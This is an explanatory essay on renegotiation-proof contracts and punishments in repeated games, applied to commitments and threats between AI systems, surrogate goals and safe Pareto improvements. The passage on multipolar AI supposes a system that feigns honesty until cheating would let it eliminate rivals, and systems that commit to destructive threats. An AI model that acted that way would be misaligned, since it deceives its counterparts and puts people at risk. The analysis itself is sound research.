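# Renegotiation-proof agreements and AI commitment problems

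## What is a renegotiation-proof contract, and why does the chance to renegotiate matter?

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if its parties will never find a later change that they all prefer. Economists developed the idea in the late 1980s, in work on contracts that the parties can rewrite and in parallel work on the punishments that sustain cooperation in repeated games. The idea is also relevant to AI systems, which may bind themselves by code, threaten one another, or receive new objectives from their developers.

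A commitment is a step that binds an agent's later behaviour, such as signing a contract, publishing code that runs without further permission, or changing its objective. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Renegotiation is a change to an agreement that all its parties accept. In a breach, one party breaks the agreement alone, leaving the others with whatever remedy the law or their own power gives them. A commitment can be secure against breach but still open to renegotiation. For example, a court will usually hold a tenant to a lease he regrets, but it will not stop the landlord and tenant from ending the lease together.

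A renegotiation-proof contract is one that the parties would not all agree to change at any later stage. Strulovici (2017), in *Contract Negotiation and Screening with Persistent Information*, loosely describes such contracts as ones that nobody can Pareto improve after any history. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, define the idea precisely by modeling renegotiation as a game. One side may propose a new contract, and the other either accepts it or keeps the old one. The original contract is renegotiation-proof if this game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy) where the original contract remains unchanged.

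Suppose an AI developer promises to retire any model that fails a certain test, or an AI system writes a rule into its successor. As with two firms, the question is who could later agree to undo the promise or rule. The danger is breach if the developer can drop it alone. If dropping it requires the consent of a regulator, a customer or the successor system, and all of them would want to drop it when the time comes, the danger is renegotiation, which stronger protection against unilateral change does not prevent.

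### How a welcome change does harm in advance

Parties may want to rule out a later change to their contract, even one they would all welcome at the time, because expecting the change can weaken incentives beforehand. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) retell a standard example in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the studying is over and everyone, including the teacher, would rather cancel. But pupils who expect the cancellation have little reason to study, and getting them to study was the test's only purpose.

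In that example, studying is an irreversible act that changes what the parties want. New information can also change what they want, as in this rental problem with illustrative numbers. A seller rents out a machine for two periods. The buyer values its use at either 3 or 1 per period, with equal probability, and only he knows which. Neither side discounts the future. If the seller can commit to a price of 3 in both periods, a high-value buyer pays 6 in total, a low-value buyer rents nothing, and the seller's expected revenue is 3.

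Now suppose the seller and buyer can talk again after a refusal. A buyer who turned down the first offer presumably has the low value, so holding out for 3 would earn the seller nothing in the second period. A price of 1, or slightly less, suits them both. But the high-value buyer expects this price cut. If he refuses at first and rents at 1 later, he keeps a surplus of 3 − 1 = 2. He will therefore sign for both periods only if he keeps at least 2 of the 6 that the machine is worth to him, so he pays at most 4. The seller's expected revenue falls to ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. She still earns more by separating the two kinds of buyer than by renting to everyone at 1, which would bring her 2, but the prospect of a price cut has lowered her expected revenue by half a unit.

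Only the seller loses here. The high-value buyer gains, and the machine sits idle less often. But when the parties share the benefit of the original terms, the prospect of renegotiation can leave all of them worse off when they sign.

### Dewatripont's labour contract

Insurance is one case where the chance to renegotiate matters. *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (Dewatripont, 1989) extends Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's model of labour contracts, in which only the firm knows how profitable it is, by letting employment vary from one period to the next. If the parties can commit not to renegotiate, the Grossman–Hart contract repeats in every period. If they can't, information revealed early under the contract makes a Pareto improvement possible later.

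The 1990 survey by Dewatripont and Maskin explains the logic using a two-date model with a risk-averse firm and an insurer. The firm wants a payment when its profitability is low. The insurer can observe employment but not profitability, so a thriving firm would claim to be struggling in order to get the payment. The contract therefore pays more only if the firm keeps its workforce inefficiently small, which hurts a struggling firm less than a thriving one.

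Suppose the wage is 10 at each date, and the last worker adds output worth 12 if the firm is struggling and 20 if it is thriving. Not hiring him costs a struggling firm 2 at each date and a thriving firm 10. A thriving firm that pretends to struggle therefore gives up 20 over the two dates, so the contract can pay a struggling firm up to 20 more than a thriving one without tempting anybody to lie.

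But the insurer learns from the low employment at the first date that the firm is struggling. Keeping the worker out then serves no purpose, and the firm and the insurer can gain 2 between them if the firm hires him at the second date. Suppose the insurer demands all of that 2 in return for agreeing. A thriving firm that lied at the first date can now hire him too, earning 10 and paying the insurer 2. Its lie costs it only 2 at the second date instead of 10. The largest difference in payments that the contract can support therefore drops from 20 to 12, and the firm carries more risk than under a contract that nobody could revise.

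If the contract fixes one employment level for each state and date, Dewatripont and Maskin find two ways it can survive renegotiation. Employment at the first date can be the same in both states, so that it reveals nothing. Alternatively, employment at the second date can already be efficient for the struggling firm, with the last worker's output worth exactly his wage, so that there is nothing left to improve. A mixture is also possible, in which a thriving firm sometimes chooses the low employment level. The insurer, unsure which kind of firm it faces, then hesitates to offer better terms that a thriving firm would also take. In general, information comes out more slowly.

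The rental example shows how the seller can gain from this slowness. Suppose four buyers in five now have the high value, and one in eight of those refuses at first. A third of all refusals then come from high-value buyers, so a second-period price of 3 earns the seller as much as a price of 1, and she has no reason to cut it. High-value buyers get no surplus whether they rent early or late, so some are willing to refuse at first. The seller expects 4.5, compared with 3.4 if every high-value buyer signed at once for 4, and 4.8 with full commitment. At the original equal odds, the same approach brings only 2.25, less than the 2.5 from immediate separation, so the seller gains from revealing buyers' values slowly only when high-value buyers are common enough.

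### Selling, renting and the degree of commitment

Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole asked in 1988 how much a seller loses under different degrees of commitment, and whether it matters if she sells a durable good or rents it out. Liang, in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a set of lecture notes on their paper, summarises the model. One seller with no production costs faces one buyer, whose value is high or low, over a finite number of periods. Both apply the same discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 giving the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. High-value buyers are likely enough that a fully committed seller would serve only them. When the seller can recognise the buyer from one period to the next, her expected profit takes one of three values:

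| | Full commitment | Long-term contract open to renegotiation | Short-term contracts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | highest | middle | middle |
| Rental | highest | middle | lowest |

A renegotiable rental contract does exactly as well as selling with no commitment because the seller can make the same price changes in both. A buyer who accepts early owns the good or holds a contract that the seller cannot change without his consent, so she cannot raise the price once she knows his value. But nothing stops her from offering a lower price to a buyer who has refused, which reduces her profit.

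Short-term rental removes the buyer's protection too. Suppose the first rental example lasts three periods and the parties contract for one period at a time. A high-value buyer who rents at the start reveals his value and pays 3 in each later period. If he refuses and passes for a low-value buyer, he rents at 1 twice and keeps a surplus of 4. To make him rent openly in the first period, the seller would have to charge 3 − 4 = −1, which means paying him to take the machine. A low-value buyer would also take that money and then stop renting. So the seller learns nothing in the first period. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which a party hides its strength because the other side would use the knowledge to demand more. Liang also reports that short-term rental earns the full-commitment profit when buyers are anonymous, because the seller cannot use a customer's earlier purchases to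 set his price.

The loss grows with the length of the relationship. With ten periods and equal odds of a high-value or low-value buyer, a committed seller expects to earn 15. If a refusal brings the price down to 1 for the remaining nine periods, a high-value buyer pays at most 12 in total and the seller expects 10.5, hardly more than the 10 from charging everyone 1. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) similarly summarizes the research on repeated pricing without commitment, which began with Hart and Tirole, as showing that the seller cannot hope for more than trivial revenue over a long horizon.

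The table also separates renegotiation from breach. A long-term contract protects the buyer from changes he dislikes, which also benefits the seller because the buyer is more willing to reveal his value, but it doesn't prevent changes that both sides want. Outsiders can help prevent breach. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), in *Turning the Ratchet*, study an employer who can bind herself for only one period at a time but deals with many workers. If she breaks a promise to one worker, the others see it and stop revealing how able they are, and under some conditions that threat is enough to make her keep her promises. It is hard to see how outsiders could prevent renegotiation in the same way, because when both parties are content with the new terms, no one has a grievance for others to act on.

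### The renegotiation-proofness principle

If the parties foresee a renegotiation, they can write its result into the contract from the start. This is the renegotiation-proofness principle. It lets economists look for the best contract among those that nobody will want to change, without tracking every possible revision.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, consider a principal who hires a risk-averse agent, cannot see how hard the agent works, and may propose a new contract after the work is done but before its result is known. They give a short proof that if the parties would sign contract A and later replace it with B, they can sign B at the outset and it will not be replaced. Any contract C that could replace B would leave the agent at least as well off, however hard he had worked, and give the principal more. But then the principal would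 have proposed C instead of B when she was revising A, so no such C can exist.

Under the principle, the parties can write the expected renegotiation into the original contract and avoid a second round of bargaining, but the chance to renegotiate still weakens the agent's incentive to work. The agent's pay must depend on the result to give him a reason to work hard, which exposes him to luck. Once he has worked, that risk serves no purpose, so a principal who is sure that he worked hard will offer him a safe wage instead. An agent who expects this offer will not work hard. Fudenberg and Tirole show that a renegotiation-proof contract can still produce high effort some of the time, provided the agent also slacks with high enough probability. A safe wage high enough for a hard worker to accept would then overpay a slacker, and the principal, who cannot tell them apart, keeps the original contract.

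Fudenberg and Tirole note that the proof depends heavily on the principal making the offers. When the party with private information proposes the change, the proposal may reveal information. According to Dewatripont and Maskin's 1990 survey, the results still hold for such proposals in a two-period model with one chance to renegotiate, but not in models with three or more periods.

The renegotiation-proofness principle also requires that the original contract be able to reach every outcome that renegotiation could reach. Brennan and Watson (2013), in *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation*, show that the principle can fail where changing a contract costs money. Suppose two traders would each pay a lawyer 30 to revise their deal. A contract that gives them the same payoffs without revision must make each of them lose 30 some other way, such as by giving it to charity,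 and not every legal setting allows such terms. Brennan and Watson also show that the set of payoffs a contract can achieve grows as renegotiation becomes costlier, so easier renegotiation still limits what contracts can achieve.

All this presumes complete contracts, which cover every contingency the parties can observe. Where they have left gaps, later renegotiation may well help them.

### Can the parties shut the door?

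Courts generally refuse to enforce a clause forbidding changes to a contract, which would be the simplest remedy. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) cites a 1919 New York judgment in which Justice Cardozo struck down such a clause, writing that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

The parties might instead agree to forfeit a large sum to an outsider if they ever renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin point out in their 1990 survey that the outsider can be bribed. If the old terms are inefficient, renegotiating them produces a gain, and the original parties can give the outsider part of it for waiving the penalty. The outsider then becomes another party to the renegotiation, unless he cares more about a reputation for refusing bribes than about the bribe.

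Physical rigidity is more dependable. In the insurance example, a firm that cannot adjust its workforce between two similar dates has nothing to renegotiate, so the full-commitment contract is possible again. Dewatripont and Maskin showed in 1995 that ignorance can also help. An owner may do better by not monitoring a manager's investment, even if monitoring is free, because what she learned would give them a reason to revise the contract before the manager hires his staff.

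Attar and colleagues offer a more surprising device that suits commitments made in code. They add a private channel between the agent and the contract to Fudenberg and Tirole's setting. If the principal proposes new terms, the agent can secretly report this to the contract, which then tosses a coin and shows the result only to her. Depending on the toss, her original terms either improve, and she keeps the original contract, or worsen, and she takes the principal's offer. The principal must honour the improved terms if she keeps the contract, and that risk makes any attempt to renegotiate too costly for him, so in equilibrium he makes no offer. The agent always works hard, and the parties obtain everything that full commitment would have given them.

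No court has to forbid anything, and no trusted third party is involved. The paper includes a working version as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. It uses a standard cryptographic technique for posting a sealed message and opening it later. The seal matters because if the principal could see the agent's report or the coin while renegotiation was still open, he could tailor his offer to it, and the punishment would no longer deter him.

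## Which punishments survive if the parties can talk again?

Courts and smart contracts enforce an agreement from outside, but two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can also enforce one themselves by threatening to treat each other worse after a breach. Economists study such agreements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices each period and can respond to what happened earlier. A threat is usually considered credible if it is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where, after any history of play, no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

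Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, give a small example of what this standard leaves out. Two players meet twice and each time choose A, B or C. Each gets 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 1 if both choose C. If one chooses B and the other A, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0. Every other combination gives both 0. They agree to choose A at the first meeting, then B at the second if both kept to the agreement and C if either cheated. Keeping to the agreement earns a player 4 + 3 = 7, and cheating earns 5 + 1 = 6. The threat to choose C is credible in the usual sense, because a player who expects the other to choose C can do no better than choose C too.

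But suppose the players can talk before the second meeting. After a breach, both would rather have 3 than 1, so they would agree to drop the punishment. A cheater who foresees this expects 5 + 3 = 8, so the agreement to choose A fails. The best the players can then do is choose B twice, for 6 each. As with the contracts described earlier, both end up worse off overall because they can make a change that both welcome at the time.

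Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, and Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same minimal test for games with no fixed end. A continuation is the play that an equilibrium prescribes after a given history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for everyone than another of its own continuations. The rationale is that players who believe in an equilibrium already believe in all its continuations, so they can easily agree to leave a bad one for another that both prefer. A breach can still move the players to a continuation that the offender likes less, provided the other player does not lose as well.

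### Penance in the prisoner's dilemma

Farrell and Maskin use this version of the prisoner's dilemma, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a long-run payoff expressed as a per-period average puts weight 1 − δ = 0.1 on the current period and 0.9 on everything after it. Cooperating forever is then worth 2 to each player.

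The textbook way to sustain cooperation is to threaten permanent mutual defection. A player who cheats gets 3 once and 0 in every later round, an average of 0.3, so the threat would easily deter cheating if players believed it. But once the punishment starts, both players average 0, and both would get 2 by forgiving the breach and cooperating again. Mutual cooperation is a continuation of the same equilibrium, so permanent defection fails the test.

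Now suppose that the offender must instead cooperate for one period while the other player defects, after which both return to cooperation. From the start of this punishment, the offender averages 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7, and the punisher averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. The punisher has no reason to forgive, because forgiving would lower its average to 2. Cheating yields 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.83, which is less than the 2 from continued cooperation. An offender who refuses the punishment gets 0 this period and faces the same punishment in the next, for an average of 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, so it does better to accept. No continuation is worse for both players than another, so the equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof.

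This strategy, which later writers call penance, settled an early dispute. Farrell had conjectured in 1983 that only constant defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, using punishments from which the punisher always profits. A review of the version published in 1989 calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin (1989), in a short reply titled *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accept the correction and add that cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors as it would without renegotiation. With the payoffs above, the threat of permanent defection deters cheating if 3(1 − δ) ≤ 2, that is, if δ is at least 1/3, and one period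 of penance works over the same range.

### What a punishment must do

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually kind to the punisher. For two-player games in general, Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 gives the conditions that a punishment must meet. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs that the players want to sustain, each higher than the player could guarantee itself. Let aⁱ be a pair of actions for punishing player i, and let j be the other player. Write gⱼ(aⁱ) for what the punisher earns in a period of punishment, and cᵢ(aⁱ) for the most that the offender could earn in that period by abandoning its own part and responding as profitably as it can. The payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof for all discount factors close enough to 1 if, for each player i, some aⁱ satisfies

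cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

The first inequality ensures that an offender cannot escape its punishment by cheating, because even its best deviation earns less than the agreed payoff. The second ensures that the punisher earns at least as much as under the agreement, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The players repeat aⁱ for long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, then return to the original plan. The conditions are also nearly necessary, because any weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs must satisfy them with the first inequality weakened to "at most". *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) corrects a false step in the original proof that the conditions suffice.

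In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher gets 3 while the offender does its penance, and an offender who defects instead gets 0, so every mutually beneficial agreement survives renegotiation. Agreements are harder to sustain under price competition. In Farrell and Maskin's version of Bertrand duopoly, two firms with no costs set prices, and buyers go to the cheaper one. The firms can earn a total of 1 per period by colluding at the monopoly price. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split of that profit that gives each firm something.

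A punishment of firm 1 survives renegotiation only if firm 2 earns at least its agreed share while carrying it out. If firm 2 charges a fixed price, firm 1 can undercut it slightly and take almost all of that profit, so firm 2 must choose its price at random. With total profit set to 1, firm 2 can expect to earn at most π(1 − ln π) while holding firm 1's best cheating profit to π. If the firms agreed to split the profit 75–25, holding the smaller firm to 0.25 leaves the larger one with about 0.60 during the punishment instead of its usual 0.75, so both would rather drop the punishment. Punishments of both firms can survive only when each firm's share exceeds about 0.318. In Cournot duopoly, where firms choose quantities and cannot undercut each other in this way, a share above 1/9 is enough.

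Renegotiation can rule out every punishment, as a modified game of stone-scissors-paper shows. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. Playing at random gives each player 1/3 on average, and taking turns to win would give each 1/2. Suppose player 2, as punisher, makes its most frequent choice with probability m. Player 1 can then win with probability m by choosing whatever beats it. Player 2 cannot win more often than that, because only one of player 2's choices beats any given choice by player 1, and player 2 makes no choice with probability above m. So a punisher never earns more than the offender could earn by cheating. It follows that the two players' payoffs are equal in every continuation. If two continuations gave different payoffs, both players would therefore prefer the same one. They would renegotiate out of any punishment, so only the one-shot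 equilibrium survives.

This last case is an exception, because changing the stone-scissors-paper payoffs slightly restores an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that patient players have such an equilibrium in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions. The duopoly results are more typical of how renegotiation limits players, who can still cooperate but cannot divide the gains in every way they might have chosen.

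### Where the weak test falls short

Always defecting passes the weak test because every continuation is the same, but both players would do better by switching to cooperation backed by penance. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than another equilibrium that passes. In the prisoner's dilemma with patient players, only efficient outcomes meet this stronger standard.

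In Bertrand duopoly with patient firms, no equilibrium meets the strong standard. The random prices needed for punishment waste some profit, and the firms can always find another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that both prefer to the punishment. Farrell and Maskin concede that the strong standard may be too demanding, because the equilibrium the players would switch to might not itself be credible. They say Bernheim and Ray's alternative always has a solution, though in the prisoner's dilemma it sometimes permits only cyclical behaviour.

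Fines can survive renegotiation because they move value from the offender to the punisher without destroying it, which gives the punisher a reason to insist on them. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) let players pay fines to each other. If the players are patient and have enough to spend in each period, strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria exist, and all of them are approximately efficient. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that a player facing a very lopsided punishment might refuse to pay because it seems unfair, even if refusing leaves that player worse off.

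Ray doubts that the weak test captures even the consistency of a single equilibrium. In his example, two one-shot equilibria have payoffs of (1, 2) and (2, 1), and another pair of actions has payoffs of (8, 8). A theory of the game that allows only the two equilibria passes the weak test, since neither is better for both players. But players who expect (1, 2) from tomorrow onward can still take the (8, 8) actions today. With a discount factor of 0.9, their discounted average payoffs rise to 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. They need no threat to support this plan, because neither can gain by deviating from the (8, 8) actions. The weak test misses the improvement because it compares only continuations already in the theory, and this plan adds a new period before an old continuation.

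### What happens when an offer fails

In all these definitions, the players move to a better continuation without any explicit bargaining. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, model the bargaining and find that the best play under agreement generally requires inefficient play under disagreement. In an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, they explain that the older approach leaves no role for bargaining power, because players who must behave equally well whether or not they reach a deal have nothing to bargain over. Real negotiators do destroy value while they disagree, as in strikes and lockouts.

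A punishment can deter cheating even if the players renegotiate it every time, because the offender bargains from a weak position. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1 has cheated and, if talks fail, must do its period of penance, which gives −1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Agreeing to cooperate at once raises their joint payoff for the period from 2 to 4. With equal bargaining power they split the extra 2, so player 1 cooperates and pays player 2 a sum of 2, leaving player 1 with 0 and player 2 with 4. Player 1's average payoff from that point is 1.8, so cheating yields 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.92, less than the 2 it would get by continuing to cooperate.

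Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, go further and let the players' response depend on who made an offer and who refused it. Suppose Ann and Bob are stuck in an outcome that is bad for both, and Bob could propose a better one. If refusing would lead to an outcome that Ann likes even more than his proposal, she will refuse. If Bob likes that outcome less than the present one, he does better to say nothing. The bad outcome then survives although both players would prefer to leave it. The secret coin toss that Attar and colleagues added to contracts works similarly, by putting a player who proposes new terms at a disadvantage. Under such norms, renegotiation does not limit what very patient players can sustain in the prisoner's dilemma. It still matters in a pure coordination game with one outcome that is best for everybody. A refusal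 there can only lead to something worse, so players accept any proposal to move to the best outcome.

Miller and Watson assume that play after failed talks does not depend on how the talks failed, which rules out rewarding a party for refusing a proposal. Neither this assumption nor its opposite is obviously right for all settings. The choice between them matters a great deal, because if play can depend on how talks failed, a punishment that hurts both sides can last as long as the parties have a settled way of punishing whoever proposes to end it.

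### Punishment among many partners

Farrell and Maskin were not convinced that their concepts suit games with more than two players, where a smaller group might make its own deal. For example, a firm that has cheated one worker could try to win back the others one at a time. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study a community whose members meet in pairs and choose how much effort to make for each other. If everyone sees every breach, the offender must work for its next partner and get nothing back as punishment, while all other pairs keep cooperating. This sustains as much effort as the players could achieve without renegotiation. Earlier studies had found that renegotiation reduced cooperation more, partly because they assumed that both partners would behave alike after a breach.

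If only the two partners see what happens between them, the community cannot organise penance in this way, but it can rely on contagion, in which anyone who suffers a breach stops working for others, who then do the same. Ali and colleagues let each pair renegotiate privately once both know that cooperation has broken down. Renegotiation weakens the punishment, but under mild conditions the proportional loss of cooperation shrinks to zero as the community grows. When one employer deals with many workers who can warn each other, private renegotiation does not reduce cooperation at all.

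Later work allows for larger groups. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model the promises and punishments that can deter coalitions from breaking away. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, consider insiders who negotiate repeatedly while others are excluded. The insiders' promises to outsiders cannot last past the next renegotiation, because the outsiders take no part in the bargaining and so cannot defend those promises.

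### AI systems that can or cannot ignore an offer

These economists were not writing about AI, so applying their results to it takes some inference. Two AI systems might trade computing power for their owners every day, with no court to enforce their deals. If each can accept a new offer after a breach, a threat to stop trading forever should deter little, at least where nobody is punished for making offers. A threat to make the offender supply a day's computing for free should work better, provided both systems care enough about future trade and can tell who broke the deal.

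If a system has irrevocably committed itself to punish, its punishment need not be renegotiation-proof, because the punishment continues if even one party cannot consent to changing it. The benefit of this commitment depends on the game. In Bertrand duopoly, it could support a 75–25 split that renegotiation would undo. In the prisoner's dilemma, it adds nothing, since penance already sustains cooperation at the same discount factors.

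A commitment to permanent defection does harm when deterrence fails, perhaps because a system misreads a cooperative move as a defection. With the payoffs above, one period of penance lowers the players' joint average from 4 to 3.8, while permanent defection lowers it to 0. The committed system must keep defecting even after both sides have discovered the mistake.

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys whether and how AI systems could make such commitments and get others to believe them. Leskelä wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict involving advanced AI. Early writers on AI safety often imagined systems that could read each other's code. Leskelä thinks this less likely if developers keep producing systems by large-scale training, since the resulting systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are.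 Even a system that redesigned itself to be readable could have arranged something in its surroundings beforehand that its code might not reveal.

The other routes have problems too. Several systems could jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to check their intentions, but running it might use more resources than the extra cooperation is worth. Two systems that cannot judge each other might rely on a third that both trust, if such a system exists. A system could hand the decision to a delegate with different incentives, but the others would still have to verify the delegate. A good record is weak evidence when the stakes are rising, because a system that plans to cheat has reason to stay honest until cheating would let it eliminate its rivals.

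Simple automatic devices are easier to verify. Leskelä's example is a Soviet nuclear control system, presumably built so that sensor readings alone could trigger retaliation. Such devices work badly in unexpected situations, and she notes that weather anomalies have contributed to near-launches under nuclear deterrence. She expects that AI systems will usually find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because the other side must make an effort to check a commitment, and the target of a threat may decline to do so. Simple devices are the exception, because they suit destructive threats but may be unable to represent a complicated trade.

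Penance is closer to the complicated trade, because a device that enforced it would have to identify the offender, accept compensation and then stop. Together, Leskelä's analysis and the economics suggest, though neither establishes it, that the punishments AI systems could most easily prove they will carry out may be the ones both sides would most want to call off.

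## Can changing an AI's objective make conflict less costly?

If destructive threats are the easiest commitments for AI systems to prove, one response is to let the systems bargain as before but make a breakdown less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whichever strategies from a stated class they originally used. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021; expanded journal version 2022). They consider principals who let delegates play a game for them, trust the delegates' judgment, and can jointly change the delegates' utility functions, the numerical objectives they pursue.

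In their Demand Game, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's delegate either demands the desert (D) or refrains (R), and either raises a military (M) or sends only the country's leader (L). The first country's payoff comes first:

| | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, with military (DM)** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, with military (RM)** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
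| **Demand, leader only (DL)** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader only (RL)** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

RM has a higher payoff than DL or RL whatever the other country does, so neither delegate will go without a military. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left, including a war in which each side loses 5.

Suppose the countries simply ban armies. Demanding then always pays 1 more than refraining, so both delegates demand and each country gets 1. That is peaceful, but a country that would have won 2 in the original game is worse off. The countries therefore also tell their delegates to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −5 to each side:

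| Original play | Original payoffs | New play | Payoffs the delegates pursue | Payoffs the countries receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −5, −5 | DL, DL | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument requires two assumptions. The first is that removing a strictly dominated action, one that always gives a lower payoff than some other action, does not change how the delegates play. The second is that they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by relabelling the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding another constant. Under these assumptions, delegates who would have gone to war now both choose DL, and every other outcome keeps its original payoffs.

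The countries can agree to the new instructions without forecasting what their delegates will do. This matters because the original game has several equilibria and no agreed way to choose among them. If each country expects to win 2, no fixed settlement can satisfy both, since no outcome gives them more than 2 in total. But both can accept the new instructions, because whichever country would have won under the original ones still wins.

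The second assumption is easier to doubt. A human delegate might bargain more boldly knowing nobody will die, even if a clash costs him just as much pay. The assumption is more plausible for software that actually pursues the numbers it receives.

Each country must also make its instruction depend on the other's, because a delegate free to choose DM against an unarmed opponent would get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding, so each country can, in effect, tell its delegate to play the new game if the other country's instruction matches its own, and to play DM otherwise. A country that deviates can then get at most 0, which is its lowest possible payoff in the new game.

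Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) under their assumptions is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed SPI if it also receives the matching of outcomes, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. The search becomes easy if the principals can invent new actions and attach any feasible payoffs to them.

Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 always gains by stealing from it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both robots. If Robot 1's owner commits it not to steal, Robot 2 can stop guarding. But this commitment also changes Robot 1's payoffs for two projects the robots must choose between, and Robot 2's owner might lose if the choice changed. Robot 1's owner therefore gives it a utility function that leaves the choice of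 project unchanged.

### A harmless target for threats

A surrogate goal is an objective that an agent adds to its own so that others direct threats at the added objective instead of what the agent originally cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes the added goal as a "honeypot".

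Suppose a threatener demands 10 from an AI system and commits to destroying something the system values at 50 if the system refuses. The threatener would lose 4 by carrying out the threat. The system gives in to such demands 70% of the time, since always giving in would invite more of them. The threatener expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, and the system expects to lose 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22.

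Now suppose the system's developers make it care just as much about keeping a worthless brass cube intact, and the threatener would lose only 3 by smashing it. If the system still gives in 70% of the time, the threatener expects 7 − 0.9 = 6.1 from threatening the cube, so it threatens the cube instead. The expected loss, judged by the system's original goals, falls from 22 to 7.

The switch depends on the system conceding about as often as before. If it gave in to threats against the cube only 60% of the time, the threatener would expect 4.8 and go back to the original target. If it gave in 90% of the time, it would concede more on average, and the higher profit would attract more threats. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni calls a policy that responds alike to both kinds of threat "concession-equivalent" and points out that an agent could adopt one without broadly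 changing its preferences.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a key obstacle. Smashing the cube might cost some threateners more, perhaps because of how third parties would react. If it cost them 6, they would expect only 5.2 from threatening the surrogate and would keep threatening the original goal. The system could attract them by giving in to surrogate threats about 74% of the time, but threats would then become more profitable for everyone whose cost is lower. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this tension between drawing threats to the surrogate and leaving threateners no better off than before.

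### When someone can change the objective back

Developers have less reason to keep a surrogate goal once a threat arrives. The system is about to give up 10 to save a brass cube that its developers don't care about, so they would rather delete the goal, refuse the demand and let the threatener smash the cube. A threatener that expects this would lose 3 by threatening the cube, so it would threaten the original goal instead.

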